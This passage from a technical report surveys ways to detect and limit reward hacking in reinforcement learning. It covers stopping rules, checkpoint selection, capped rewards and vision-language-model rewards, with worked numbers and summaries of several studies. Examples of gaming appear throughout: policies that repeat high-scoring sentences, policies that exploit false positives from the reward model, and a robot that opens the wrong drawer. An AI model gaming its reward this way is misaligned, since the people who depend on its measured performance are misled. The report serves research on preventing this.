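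In the cases where true reward fell without the rule, the rule usually lost more true reward than it saved. According to a line the researchers fitted to these cases, the rule saved as much as it lost, on average, only when the fall reached about 21 percent of the difference between the worst and best policies. The fit is rough, but most falls were much smaller than that.

### Why caution costs so much

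The rule stops as soon as the reward under any function within θ of the proxy would fall, even if it would keep rising under nearly all the others. If the robot's customers care only about doorstep deliveries, stopping at the side of the square captures a third of the gain. A rule that stopped only after a measured decline would have let the robot continue to the corner, but it would require evaluations of true performance.

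The loss depends strongly on the angle θ, because the rule ends the run once the path turns more than 90° − θ away from the proxy's arrow. A bound of 10° allows turns of up to 80°, while a bound of 60° allows only 30°. Karwowski and colleagues accordingly found smaller losses at small angles. But small angles are rare without good information about the true reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes that almost all pairs of reward functions are close to orthogonal. A team with little evidence about its proxy would therefore need a bound near 90° and have to stop at almost the first turn.

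It might be better to treat the stopping condition as a cue to learn more about the true reward. An appendix describes an algorithm that requests a better proxy, with a smaller angle, whenever the current one becomes too ambiguous to continue safely. The researchers prove that the algorithm reaches the best policy if the angle eventually shrinks to zero, but they didn't test the algorithm.

### What a language model would need

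To use the rule on a language model, a team would need a reliable bound on θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the learning algorithm and the amount of data, or from expert judgments of true reward. They point to *STARC* (2023), which defines a family of distances between reward functions that includes this angle. Designing a new distance probably wouldn't help much. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that any distance that bounds the worst-case loss from both above and below must agree with this family up to constant factors.

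Human labels on ordinary answers reveal little about the angle, because the angle depends on every possible answer. A commenter on the blog post made a related objection, that Goodhart's law concerns failures of generalisation rather than approximation. For example, the number of dead snakes turned in for a bounty was a useful measure of snake reduction until people began farming snakes, and then it failed completely. The theorem covers such a proxy only if the bound on the angle is large enough to allow for snake farms, which someone would have to anticipate.

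The polytope is the other obstacle, because an environment with 16 states and 4 actions already has 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, deterministic policies. The researchers avoided listing them by comparing successive policies directly, but their projection also takes too much computation when there are many states. They designed an approximation that needs less computation but didn't implement it.

The geometry suits language models poorly, even with unlimited computing power. If a prompt is the state and a whole answer is the action, the space has a coordinate for every possible string of text. Almost all of these strings are gibberish, but each counts as much as a sensible answer, so the angle would depend mainly on how the two rewards score gibberish. A trained language model also gives nearly all strings a probability close to zero, so it starts near the polytope's faces. Its first steps would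 probably be almost at right angles to the proxy's arrow, and the rule would stop the run immediately.

### Later guarantees based on the starting policy

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a proxy carrying limited information about the true reward can still improve on an uninformed policy if the agent's capabilities are constrained enough. Showing that a safe limit exists is easier than finding it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer something closer to a usable test. They replace the angle with r, the correlation between proxy and true reward on the states and actions that the starting policy visits, and prove that

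true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) × χ² ) ]

Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the starting policy. χ² is the average of p/q − 1 under the trained policy, where p and q are the discounted frequencies of each state-action pair under the trained and starting policies. For a language model that writes one answer per prompt, p and q are the probabilities of the answer under the two policies.

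The formula guarantees an improvement whenever proxy gain / √χ² is greater than √(1 − r²). This is the condition of Karwowski and colleagues with r in place of cos θ and each state-action pair weighted by how often the starting policy visits it. Gibberish therefore gets little weight, and a team could estimate r from labels on ordinary answers. But the guarantee is only that the policy is better than it was at the start, so a run could satisfy the condition well after its true reward has peaked.

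The proxy gain needed for the guarantee also rises quickly as the policy moves. χ² is always at least e^KL − 1, so at a KL divergence of 10 nats it is at least 22,000. With r = 0.6, the proxy gain would then have to exceed about 119 standard deviations, compared with at least 1.05 at 1 nat.

Laidlaw and colleagues used χ² as a penalty during training, not as a stopping rule. In their language-model test, the gold reward, supplied by a larger reward model, fell from 16.4 to 9.2 without a penalty. It rose to 16.9 with the χ² penalty and 16.8 with an ordinary KL penalty, but the difference between the two penalties was well within the variation between seeds. In simulated traffic control and glucose management, the χ² penalty achieved about 85 percent of the gain from training on the true reward. In a pandemic simulator, it achieved 11 percent. These results use the best of the penalty strengths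 tried, which a team without a gold reward would have trouble identifying.

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) instead train the policy against the worst reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Their policies had better worst-case rewards than those of Laidlaw and colleagues in all the environments tested. Yet their lower bound on the true gain, r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²), is positive under the same condition as Laidlaw and colleagues' bound, so a team can't train any further and still be guaranteed an improvement. Neither guarantee covers a policy that does things the starting policy never does, because a correlation measured on the starting policy's behaviour doesn't limit the true reward for that new behaviour.

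## Stopping on falling evaluation scores and choosing a saved checkpoint

A team that can measure true performance during training can evaluate the policy at intervals, wait for the score to fall and return to the best saved checkpoint. It doesn't need to forecast the peak or bound the error in its proxy. This rule always acts after the peak, but because the team can go back to the saved checkpoint, the delay mostly wastes compute and does little harm to quality. The rule depends on an evaluation that the policy isn't gaming, and its most detailed test used simulated training curves.

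### The patience rule

A patience rule with patience k works as follows:

1. At a fixed interval, evaluate the policy on held-out tasks and save a checkpoint.
2. If the score is the highest so far, mark that checkpoint as the best.
3. If the score is lower than the previous one, add 1 to a counter. Otherwise, reset the counter to 0.
4. When the counter reaches k, stop training and return the best checkpoint.

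Another common version stops after k evaluations without a new best score. The two rules can give different results when scores zigzag. With k = 2 and scores of 0.50, 0.47, 0.48, 0.44, 0.45 and 0.41, this version stops at the third score, while the rule above never stops, although the policy has lost 9 points by the last evaluation.

Take the invented run from the start of the report, in which gold reward began at 0.30 and peaked at 0.50 at step 100. Suppose it was 0.47 at step 80, 0.48 at step 120, 0.43 at step 140, 0.36 at step 160 and 0.20 at step 200. Without noise, the rule gives these results:

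| Steps between evaluations | k | Training stops at step | Gain captured by the last model | Gain captured by the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 120 | 90% | 100% |
| 20 | 2 | 140 | 65% | 100% |
| 20 | 3 | 160 | 30% | 100% |
| 40 | 1 | 160 | 30% | 90% |
| 40 | 2 | 200 | −50% | 90% |

For a smooth curve with one peak, the rule stops training between k − 1 and k + 1 evaluation intervals after the peak. Raising k from 1 to 3 adds 40 training steps but doesn't lower quality if the team keeps the best checkpoint. A longer interval also adds steps, and it can lower quality because the peak may fall between two evaluations.

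Noise can also make the rule keep the wrong checkpoint. If the score at step 120 came out 3 points too high, at 0.51, the 20-step rule with k = 2 would stop at step 160 instead of 140 and return the checkpoint from step 120, which has 90 percent of the gain.

Stopping too early is more serious than stopping too late, because a saved checkpoint can't recover improvement that hasn't happened yet. If true performance is flat and evaluation errors are independent, any three scores are equally likely to come in any order, so the chance of two drops in a row is one in six. Over ten evaluations, the chance of seeing two drops in a row at least once is about 77 percent, and the chance of seeing three in a row is about 23 percent. A false stop does little harm if the policy has finished improving, but a lot if it was on a temporary plateau or in a dip like those from which some *NOVER* runs recovered.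 A team can guard against this by saving the latest checkpoint as well as the best one, re-evaluating both on more tasks, and resuming training if the fall disappears.

### EvalStop

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds this rule into a scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to the graphics processors (GPUs) of a shared computing cluster. After a job's evaluation score drops twice in a row, EvalStop ends the job, keeps its best checkpoint and frees its GPUs for other jobs.

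All the evidence comes from a simulator. The researchers assumed the shapes of the training curves and trained no language models. In the main test, 80 percent of the 200 jobs used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The others used DPO or LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The simulator made 60 percent of the RLHF runs hack their reward. Evaluation scores in those runs peaked between 55 and 75 percent of the way through training and then fell. The other 40 percent improved throughout, apart from noise. The simulator evaluated each RLHF run after every 15 percent of its training, and EvalStop's input didn't include which runs were hacking.

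The researchers compared EvalStop with two simpler types of stopping rule. One ended every RLHF run at a fixed point, either 50 or 65 percent of the way through. The other ended a run when its training loss improved by less than 2 percent over three checkpoints. In the table, completion times are relative to the same scheduler without early stopping.

| Rule | Hacking runs stopped | Share of stops that were correct | Reported false-positive rate | Planned compute saved | Average completion time |
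|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at 50% | 100% | 57.1% | 64.5% | 46.5% | −45% |
| Stop at 65% | 100% | 57.1% | 64.5% | 31.7% | −30% |
| Loss plateau | 38.3% | 57.0% | 24.7% | 3.2% | −3% |
| EvalStop | 99.3% | 98.3% | 1.5% | 9.9% | −9% |

The fixed rules save the most compute because they also end every healthy RLHF run. The loss rule does badly because the simulated loss levels off at about the same point in hacking and healthy runs.

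The false-positive rates appear to include healthy LoRA and DPO jobs in the denominator, because otherwise a rule that stops every RLHF run would have a rate of 100 percent, not 64.5. Zhang and colleagues say the fixed rules end about two-thirds of the healthy RLHF runs, but they end all of them. For healthy RLHF runs alone, EvalStop's rate is about 2.3 percent (1.5/64.5), which is still very low.

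EvalStop's error rate rises sharply as evaluation scores get noisier. When the scores had a standard deviation of 0.05, EvalStop caught 88.9 percent of hacking runs. Its reported false-positive rate was 7.2 percent, which corresponds to stopping about 11 percent of healthy RLHF runs. At a standard deviation of 0.12, it caught 69.6 percent of hacking runs and stopped about 22 percent of healthy RLHF runs. An evaluation with 100 questions and a pass rate near one half has a standard error of 0.05, so the lower noise level is realistic for a small test set.

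Patience also had a large effect. With k = 1, EvalStop stopped 127 jobs according to the text and a table, though a caption says 160. Only about 92 jobs were hacking, so at least 35 of those stops were mistakes. It stopped 93 jobs with k = 2, 57 with k = 3, and two with k = 4. A peak more than halfway through a run leaves too few evaluations for four drops in a row.

Evaluating every 5 percent of training saved 24.1 percent of the compute, compared with 0.7 percent when evaluating every 30 percent. Stopping every hacking run exactly at its peak would have saved only about 19 percent, since RLHF used about 93 percent of the planned compute, about 57 percent of RLHF runs were hacking, and on average 35 percent of each hacking run came after its peak. The rest of the 24.1 percent was not a real saving, because it apparently came from stopping healthy runs, or from stopping hacking runs before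 they peaked. The paper gives no error rates for the different intervals.

Zhang and colleagues also tried giving declining jobs a lower priority instead of ending them. Average completion time more than doubled, because those jobs stayed in the system without finishing. EvalStop shortened completion times by 6.5 to 25.2 percent with all four schedulers it was added to.

The study doesn't report gain captured. It would probably be high in these simulated runs, because EvalStop keeps the best checkpoint and some evaluation always falls fairly close to the peak. Real runs may be much less tidy than the simulated ones, which have no long plateaus or temporary dips, no correlation in noise between evaluations, and no bias in the evaluation score that a policy could exploit. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing test is to replay the rule on real training logs.

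### Stopping rules that trust the training reward

Evaluations cost money, so some teams apply similar rules to the reward in the training log. Ghosh, Bhargava and Dutta (2026), in *Compute-Efficient GRPO Training*, stop when the recent improvement is a small share of the total improvement:

(Rₜ − Rₜ₋ₖ) / (Rₜ − R₁) ≤ δ

R is the average training reward, k here is the window length in steps, and δ is a small threshold. If reward has risen by 0.40 since the start but by only 0.01 over the window, the ratio is 0.01/0.40 = 0.025. In their mathematics runs with four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, 70 to 80 percent of the improvement in reward came within the first fifth of an epoch (one pass through the data). They advise stopping by about 70 to 80 percent of an epoch.

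This rule saves compute when training reward and true performance level off together, but it doesn't protect against gaming. If a policy finds a way to game the reward, the reward rises again and training continues.

*Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses patience rules to abandon bad training settings. The rules end a trial if, for k steps in a row, KL divergence rises too fast, training reward falls too fast or training reward stays at zero. In an ablation, removing these rules lowered final accuracy from 88.17 to 86.35 percent, presumably because bad trials used up time that better ones could have used. The reward conditions can catch a policy that has failed to learn, but not a successful hack, which raises training reward just as a good trial does. The KL condition might catch an abrupt hack, though it could also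 end a trial that was quickly learning the task.

A warning signal could trigger the stop instead, as the share of outlier answers did in the test by Miao and colleagues. A training team would still need a way to choose which checkpoint to return to.

### Uncertainty-guided checkpoint selection

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, choose a checkpoint from the training log alone, without a validation set. They score each checkpoint in three steps:

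1. Take all the training questions from the last δ steps before the checkpoint.
2. Rank them by uncertainty, which is the average of −ln p(token) over the tokens of the policy's answers, and keep the most uncertain p percent.
3. Average the rewards that the policy earned on those questions.

This method chooses the checkpoint with the highest average reward on the questions the policy is most uncertain about. Suppose checkpoint A earned 0.80 on all questions and 0.20 on the most uncertain ones, while checkpoint B earned 0.75 and 0.35. The method would choose B, even though A has the higher overall reward. The idea is that success on questions the policy finds hard is better evidence of general skill.

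The researchers trained three models of up to a billion parameters on each of three mathematics datasets, saving ten checkpoints per run. They compared the method with choosing a checkpoint by average training reward, choosing one by validation reward, and keeping the last one. By their count, which includes near-ties, the method did best in 20 of 36 combinations of model, training data and benchmark.

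These results are encouraging but not conclusive. Nguyen and colleagues chose p by accuracy on MATH-500, which is also one of the four benchmarks they report results on. Some of the largest gains came on a set of 50 competition problems, where 4 points is only two problems. The score can also be based on very little data. With eight questions per step and p = 3, a window of 100 steps leaves 24 questions. They report that a window of 10 steps works about as well, but a window that short would leave only two or three questions.

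None of these runs tested a gamed reward. The models were rewarded for solving mathematics problems, and the paper does not compare a proxy with a separate gold reward. If a trick earned full marks on every kind of question, including the most uncertain ones, the method would choose a fully gamed checkpoint over one without gaming. It might do better against a trick that works only on easy questions. Running the method on saved logs from the programming experiments of Beigi and colleagues would show how far the chosen checkpoint is from the peak in gold reward.

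### Choosing a checkpoint before reward spread collapses

In *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, Cha and Cho (2025) chose checkpoints for an experiment on the order of two training stages. In their PPO runs, the average and standard deviation of the reward rose together at first. Then the standard deviation fell sharply while the average kept rising, because the policy had begun to repeat a few high-scoring sentences. They kept a checkpoint with a high average reward from before the standard deviation fell. For an online version of DPO, they kept the checkpoint with the widest gap in average reward between preferred and rejected answers.

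This is closer to a test of gaming, since a model that repeats a few sentences can earn reward without the variety the researchers wanted. But the reward came directly from the model that defined the target, so there was no learned proxy with errors of its own. The researchers also report no comparison with other ways of choosing a checkpoint. The PPO rule has no numerical threshold, and a team can recognise the sharp fall only after it has happened.

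Reward spread was unusually informative in this set-up because every answer continued the same word, "The", so a narrow spread meant that the policy's answers had become alike. With many different prompts, a policy could give the same answer every time it saw a given prompt, and the average reward could still vary between prompts.

For a pass-or-fail reward, the rule could also reject real improvement. The standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the pass rate, so it is largest at a pass rate of 0.5 and falls as the pass rate rises further. If a policy improves from 50 to 90 percent without gaming the reward, the standard deviation drops from 0.50 to 0.30. In the runs of Beigi and colleagues, choosing the checkpoint with the largest standard deviation might have selected one near the peak in gold reward, but only because that peak happened to occur at a pass rate of about one half.

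Choosing a checkpoint by its score on held-out prompts doesn't prevent reward gaming from affecting the choice if the score comes from the training reward. *PragReST* (2026) trains models to understand implied meaning and selects the checkpoint that scores highest on new questions, graded by the same judge that supplied the training reward. The new questions protect against memorisation, but this rule can still favour the most heavily gamed checkpoint. The paper's final results come from separate benchmarks, which could reveal such a mistake but not correct it.

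### Which checkpoints recent projects kept

Some training reports now explain which checkpoint the researchers kept. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) trained agents for Linux security tasks with four versions of a reward. For each version, the researchers trained for 1,000 steps and tested a checkpoint every 100 steps with 100 runs on held-out tasks. With all four rewards, success on the held-out tasks eventually fell while training success stayed high. The researchers chose the checkpoint with the highest success within 20 rounds of interaction and broke ties using longer runs and success at step 1,000.

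The researchers kept a model from step 300, which had a success rate of 90 percent, compared with 76 percent before reinforcement learning. Under the simplest reward, the best checkpoint reached 88 percent and the model at step 1,000 reached 83 percent. If both figures use the 20-round limit, the step-1,000 model kept about 58 percent of the gain. Adding a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds to that reward lowered success at step 1,000 to 75 percent, which would leave no gain. The researchers attribute the decline to overfitting to the training scenarios, not to reward hacking, but returning to an earlier checkpoint works in either case.

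The checkpoint with the highest validation score isn't always much better than the last one. In one comparison in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the checkpoint with the highest validation score, from step 145, succeeded on 61.2 percent of test tasks, and the final model, from step 150, succeeded on 61.9 percent. Each figure has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the test doesn't show which was better.

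Comparing methods at their best checkpoints hides any later collapse. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026) applies the same validation rule to its own method and to all baselines, so a baseline that later collapses can still compete with its best earlier model. This is fair to the baseline, but the researchers have to analyse the full training curves separately to show the collapse.

### Training on after a rollback

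The highest-scoring checkpoint may be the wrong one to continue training from. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) started reinforcement learning from supervised models saved after 1, 8 and 16 epochs. The model from epoch 16 had a higher success rate on a single attempt than the one from epoch 8, but its reinforcement learning eventually collapsed. The researchers suggest that the model had started copying its teacher's mistakes. They now also look at answer length and at success over several attempts.

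Returning to an earlier checkpoint also leaves the flaw in the reward, so if the team resumes training with the same proxy, the policy will probably find the same trick again. The policy has a better chance of recovering if the team fixes the reward first, though how well it recovers may depend on how far back the team goes, as it did in Jin and colleagues' self-certainty run.

### Holding a reward at the level where it stops being useful

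A team can keep training but stop pursuing a reward once that reward reaches a set level. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) developed this method in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* for rewards that combine several reward models, each measuring a different aspect of quality. Each reward model has a level beyond which raising its score no longer improves true performance. They found that these levels depend strongly on how correlated the reward models are, so measuring each one separately can give the wrong limits.

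Moskovitz and colleagues' method gives each component a weight that changes during training. While a component's score is below its limit, the weight rewards the policy for raising it. As the score passes the limit, the weight falls and can become negative, which pushes the score back down. Unlike stopping the run, this lets the policy keep improving on other components. They report better evaluation performance with it.

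*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplemented the method with a single reward model. To set the limit, the researchers trained policies without a KL penalty, plotted their proxy reward against a gold model's scores, and used the proxy reward at which the gold score peaked. This requires a full overoptimized run and a gold reward before the real training begins. Moskovitz and colleagues also proposed an adaptive search that finds the limits during a single run, but the search needs some evaluation of true performance to guide it.

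A limit found this way may not transfer to a run with a KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but not the gold reward. A penalised policy would therefore reach the limit at a lower KL divergence and could stop short of the best gold reward.

Cha and Cho apply a limit to each answer's score instead of to the average. They set it at 8.46, a level that only a tenth of the target model's own text exceeded, and subtract any excess from the limit. An answer that would have scored 9.0 gets about 7.9, so the policy gains nothing by pushing an answer's score above the limit. Their policies still eventually began producing repetitive text.

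Most constrained training has a different purpose. In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), for example, the thresholds are minimums, such as the lowest acceptable safety score. A policy can exceed a minimum by any amount, so these constraints don't prevent overoptimization of the rewards they apply to.

### Selection bias

If a team picks the checkpoint with the highest of several noisy scores, that score usually overstates the model's quality, because a checkpoint can win partly by luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that this happens even when the test tasks are new to the models and the team evaluates each model only once.

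*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average overstatement when both the true differences and the errors are normally distributed:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the average highest value among as many standard normal draws as there are candidates. For ten candidates, κ is 1.54. Suppose ten checkpoints have true scores with a standard deviation of 1 point, and each measured score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Then σ is 2.6 and h² is 0.15. On average, the highest measured score is 3.4 points too high, and the checkpoint that got it is only 0.6 points better than the average checkpoint. Checkpoints from one run are usually tested on the same questions and share some of their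 errors, so the bias may be smaller.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found, in experiments with 11 open-weight models, that reported scores were consistently biased upward when the same data was used to select a tuned configuration and to score it. Reporting results on different questions avoids this bias. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) compared six checkpoints on 150 development items, chose the one from step 100, and then ran the final test on 945 other items. Using separate items removes the effect of lucky selection from the reported score, but it does not correct a bias in the judge.

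Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested how much choosing a saved checkpoint improves scores in supervised training, rather than reinforcement learning. In their main set of runs, the best and worst checkpoints of a typical run differed by 3.5 points. But in 60 mathematics runs, choosing by accuracy on about 310 validation examples beat the final checkpoint by only 0.01 points on independent questions, with a 95 percent interval from −0.33 to 0.35. Choosing by validation loss scored 0.70 points lower than keeping the final checkpoint.

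They also propose splitting the evaluation questions in half, choosing a checkpoint on one half, and measuring its advantage over the final checkpoint on both halves. If the advantage is larger on the half used for selection, the difference estimates the selection bias.

Choosing a checkpoint is easier when a run is badly overoptimized. An evaluation with an error of 2.4 points can easily distinguish a model scoring 0.50 from one scoring 0.20, but not from one scoring 0.48. A patience rule can therefore avoid most of the damage with a modest test set, even if it can't identify the exact peak.

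The same bias affects measurements of gain captured. A study that takes the highest of many noisy gold scores as the peak overstates the available gain. In the invented run, a measured peak of 0.52 instead of 0.50 would make a model at 0.48 appear to capture 82 percent of the gain instead of 90 percent. Re-evaluating the highest-scoring checkpoint on new questions would correct this.

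## Agents rewarded by vision-language models

When an agent learns from a vision-language model's judgement of its progress, true success sometimes never rises, so a stopping rule has no gain to keep. Sometimes success is still rising when training ends, but the agent is also getting better at doing the wrong thing. In such runs, the most useful decision is whether to use the reward at all, and a team can often make it before training by labelling a few attempts.

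### How a video becomes a reward

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. Robotics teams use VLMs to provide rewards because a physical robot has no simulator to track whether a drawer is open, and hand-written tests of success take a lot of work to write and break easily.

The simplest method is to ask the model whether the agent succeeded. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL the task instruction and five frames from an attempt, and had it answer 1 for success or 0 for failure. In most of their experiments, the agent received this answer as its reward once, at the end of the attempt.

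Other reward models give finer scores. RoboReward grades an attempt from 1 to 5, and Robometer estimates the probability of success. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, trained a model to estimate progress throughout an attempt, on a scale from −100 to 100. At each check, the model receives the goal, the first frame, the latest frames and its own previous estimate. It writes a short explanation of what has changed and then gives a new estimate, p. The reward is

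reward = ψ × clip(p, −c, c)

where clipping limits p to the range from −c to c, and ψ sets the scale. This formula pays for the level of progress, so an agent that hovers in a position scored at 40 collects the same reward at every step. Schroeder and colleagues also tested a version that pays for changes in progress, but found the simpler one sufficient.

### False positives under training

A false positive occurs when the VLM accepts an attempt that hasn't completed the task. Gumbsch and colleagues measured how often this happened by cutting expert demonstrations into clips that ended at successive moments. In one task, a robot arm had to place a can in the right container. The VLM accepted every clip that showed the finished task and 26.1 percent of those that didn't.

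On a test set with equal numbers of finished and unfinished clips, this VLM would be 87 percent accurate. But a new policy fails most of the time. If it succeeds in 5 of 100 attempts and the same error rates apply, the VLM will reward the 5 successes and about 25 failures. Training then makes the rewarded behaviour more common, so a failure that a static test counts only once may come to occur in nearly every attempt if the policy can easily repeat it.

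Gumbsch and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated arm that had to place a nut on a peg. They queried the VLM at every step and trained the policy only on its answers. Across five seeds, the predicted reward rose, but the policy never actually completed the task.

The error rates for this task help explain why. The VLM accepted 5.3 percent of unfinished clips but just 0.6 percent of finished ones, so it was about nine times as likely to reward an unfinished state as a finished one. Querying it at every step also gave the policy up to 100 chances per attempt to collect a false reward.

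The researchers chose this set-up to make reward hacking easy to see, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training fails completely. When the VLM judged each attempt only once, policies learned some of the other tasks, but much less well than they did with the true reward.

### Gamed rewards and weak rewards

True success can also stay near zero because the reward is too weak to learn from. Schroeder and colleagues distinguished this from gaming by comparing perceived success with true success. Perceived success is based on the highest progress the reward model predicted, and true success on the highest true reward. High perceived success with low true success indicates gaming. If both are low, the reward was probably too flat or noisy to guide the policy, a failure they call signal-limited.

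The SOLE-R1 paper compared reward models on 40 tasks in four simulators and on a real robot. Each policy started with random actions and learned only from the reward model. Policies reached at least 50 percent success on 24 tasks with SOLE-R1, 7 with GPT-5 and 5 with Gemini. The general-purpose models failed mainly because policies gamed them, while most of SOLE-R1's failures came from limits in the reward signal.

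The researchers also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and classified the errors. For GPT-5 and two Gemini models, 35 to 42 percent of failures came from reporting a success that the images contradicted, such as mistaking a hidden object for a lifted one. The figure for SOLE-R1 was 9 percent. More of its failures came from missing a brief event, such as a latch releasing (34 percent), or failing to tell whether an object was properly grasped or inserted (29 percent).

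Failed attempts in the training data seem to make a reward model harder to game. When Schroeder and colleagues trained SOLE-R1 only on expert videos, including some that were partly reversed, gaming increased substantially because the model scored states that merely looked close to the goal too highly. Removing the written explanations mostly weakened the reward rather than increasing gaming.

The comparison gives one data point per task, so it doesn't show how success changed during training. The paper's main text describes the values as averages of maximums, but an appendix describes them as the final policy's results. If the appendix is right, some policies classed as gaming their reward could have succeeded more often earlier in training.

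### Success and gaming rising together

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, found a form of gaming that a success curve doesn't reveal. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer's score as the reward. They counted a wrong-object failure whenever the robot didn't open the middle drawer far enough but pulled the upper drawer out by more than 2 centimetres.

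Success rose 10.2 percentage points from 17.2 percent, and wrong-object failures rose 10.9 points from 14.1 percent. Training on the simulator's own measure of completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.6. The pattern also appeared on a physical robot, where wrong-object failures rose from 8.3 percent of trials to 24.2 percent after training on Robometer.

The researchers also tracked five runs that began from a different policy. The table shows average changes from the start, in percentage points.

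| Training iteration | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| 20 | +3.1 | +2.0 |
| 30 | +6.2 | +2.7 |
| 40 | +8.4 | +3.8 |

Success was still rising at the last checkpoint, so a patience rule would not have stopped training. A shorter step or KL budget wouldn't have solved the problem either. Stopping at iteration 20 would have avoided about half of the added wrong-object failures but lost 63 percent of the improvement in success.

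Whether there was any gain to keep depends on how harmful it is to open the wrong drawer. If opening the wrong drawer once cancels out one success, these five runs had a net gain of 4.6 points, but the runs described first had a net loss of 0.7 points.

An ordinary accuracy test would also have missed the problem. Before training, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85 percent of the time, but above a wrong-object failure only 54 percent of the time. The overall figure was higher because most failures involved little progress and were easy to recognise.

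### Where success would peak

Luo and colleagues explain these results with a standard formula for training under a KL penalty of strength β. The ideal trained policy produces each attempt with a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(r/β)

where r is the attempt's proxy reward. A smaller β means stronger optimisation.

In the first drawer experiment, successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, so the remaining failures must have averaged about 0.18. If every attempt scored its group's average and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17 to 30 percent of attempts, and wrong-object failures from 14 to 23 percent. In the real runs, successes ended at about 27 percent and wrong-object failures at about 25 percent.

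Under this formula, any kind of attempt becomes more common while its average reward is above the policy's overall average. Wrong-object failures can therefore become more common even if they score lower than successes.

The formula also implies that success should peak when the policy's average reward over all attempts reaches the average reward of its successes. After that, higher-scoring failures start to replace successes. At the start of the runs in the table, successes averaged 0.63 and all attempts 0.34. Training raised the overall average by only 0.06, so it makes sense that success was still rising.

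In another set of experiments, the researchers froze the robot policy and trained only a selector that chose among 24 fixed noise patterns, each producing different movements. In five drawer runs, training the selector raised the average Robometer score to between 0.71 and 0.81. Successes fell in all five runs, though in two the fall was within the margin of error. In one run, successes dropped from 11 to 2 out of 32 attempts, while wrong-object failures rose from 4 to 28.

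These results fit the predicted peak, but Luo and colleagues didn't test the peak as a stopping rule. The average reward of successes can change during training, so a team using the rule would have to keep labelling some of the policy's latest attempts. The selector results also cover only the start and end of training, so success could have risen before it fell.

### Runs with no peak to stop at

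True success never rose in Gumbsch and colleagues' nut-and-peg runs, and it was still rising at the end of Luo and colleagues' drawer runs. One run in Yao and colleagues' multimodal language-model study appears to have performed best before training began.

The selector experiments provide the closest thing to a count of how often success rises or falls. Across 29 combinations of training run and test condition, success clearly fell in eight and clearly rose in eight, while the direction of change was unclear in the other 13. These proportions depend on the tasks and rewards the researchers chose, so they don't estimate how common each outcome is in practice.

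Success rose and fell most clearly when Gumbsch and colleagues trained policies on the true reward instead of a VLM reward. It peaked at around 60 to 80 percent and then declined slightly. They attribute the decline to instability in the learning algorithm, so a fall in success doesn't necessarily mean gaming, as with the Linux security agents.

If success never rises above its starting level, gain captured is undefined because the gain at the peak is zero. Checkpoint selection can at best return a policy as good as the initial one. If a run stays at zero, a patience rule that requires falling scores will never stop it, and one that requires only the lack of a new best score will stop it without any gain.

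Rejecting a badly gamed reward takes far fewer labels than locating a peak. Suppose the VLM accepts 60 percent of a policy's attempts. If that were the true success rate, the chance of finding no successes in ten randomly chosen attempts would be 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. A person could watch ten videos soon after the predicted reward starts to rise and stop the run if none shows a success. If the VLM also accepts almost no attempts, the policy may need more time, and the team has to decide how long to wait.

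### Checks before training

A small set of labelled videos can expose some bad rewards before the first training step. Gumbsch and colleagues used three demonstrations per simulated task to rewrite the VLM's instruction. A second VLM proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept a wording if it raised

share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted

Under this formula, accepting every finished clip instead of none counts only as much as reducing false positives by one percentage point. The table shows the effect on four tasks.

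| Task | Finished clips accepted, before and after | Unfinished clips accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Can in container | 100%, 68.8% | 26.1%, 0% |
| Nut on peg | 0.6%, 14.9% | 5.3%, 0% |
| Square nut on square peg | 33.3%, 6.7% | 1.4%, 0% |
| Pull box with stick | 0%, 41.3% | 0%, 0% |

The new instructions removed all false positives on these clips but led to many missed successes on two tasks. On the stick task, the original instruction had accepted nothing, so the rewrite fixed a weak reward rather than a gamed one.

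Policies trained with the new instructions generally did better, including on a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot. After around 100 attempts, the robot's success rate was about 20 percent higher than with the original instruction, and similar to the rate when training on the true reward.

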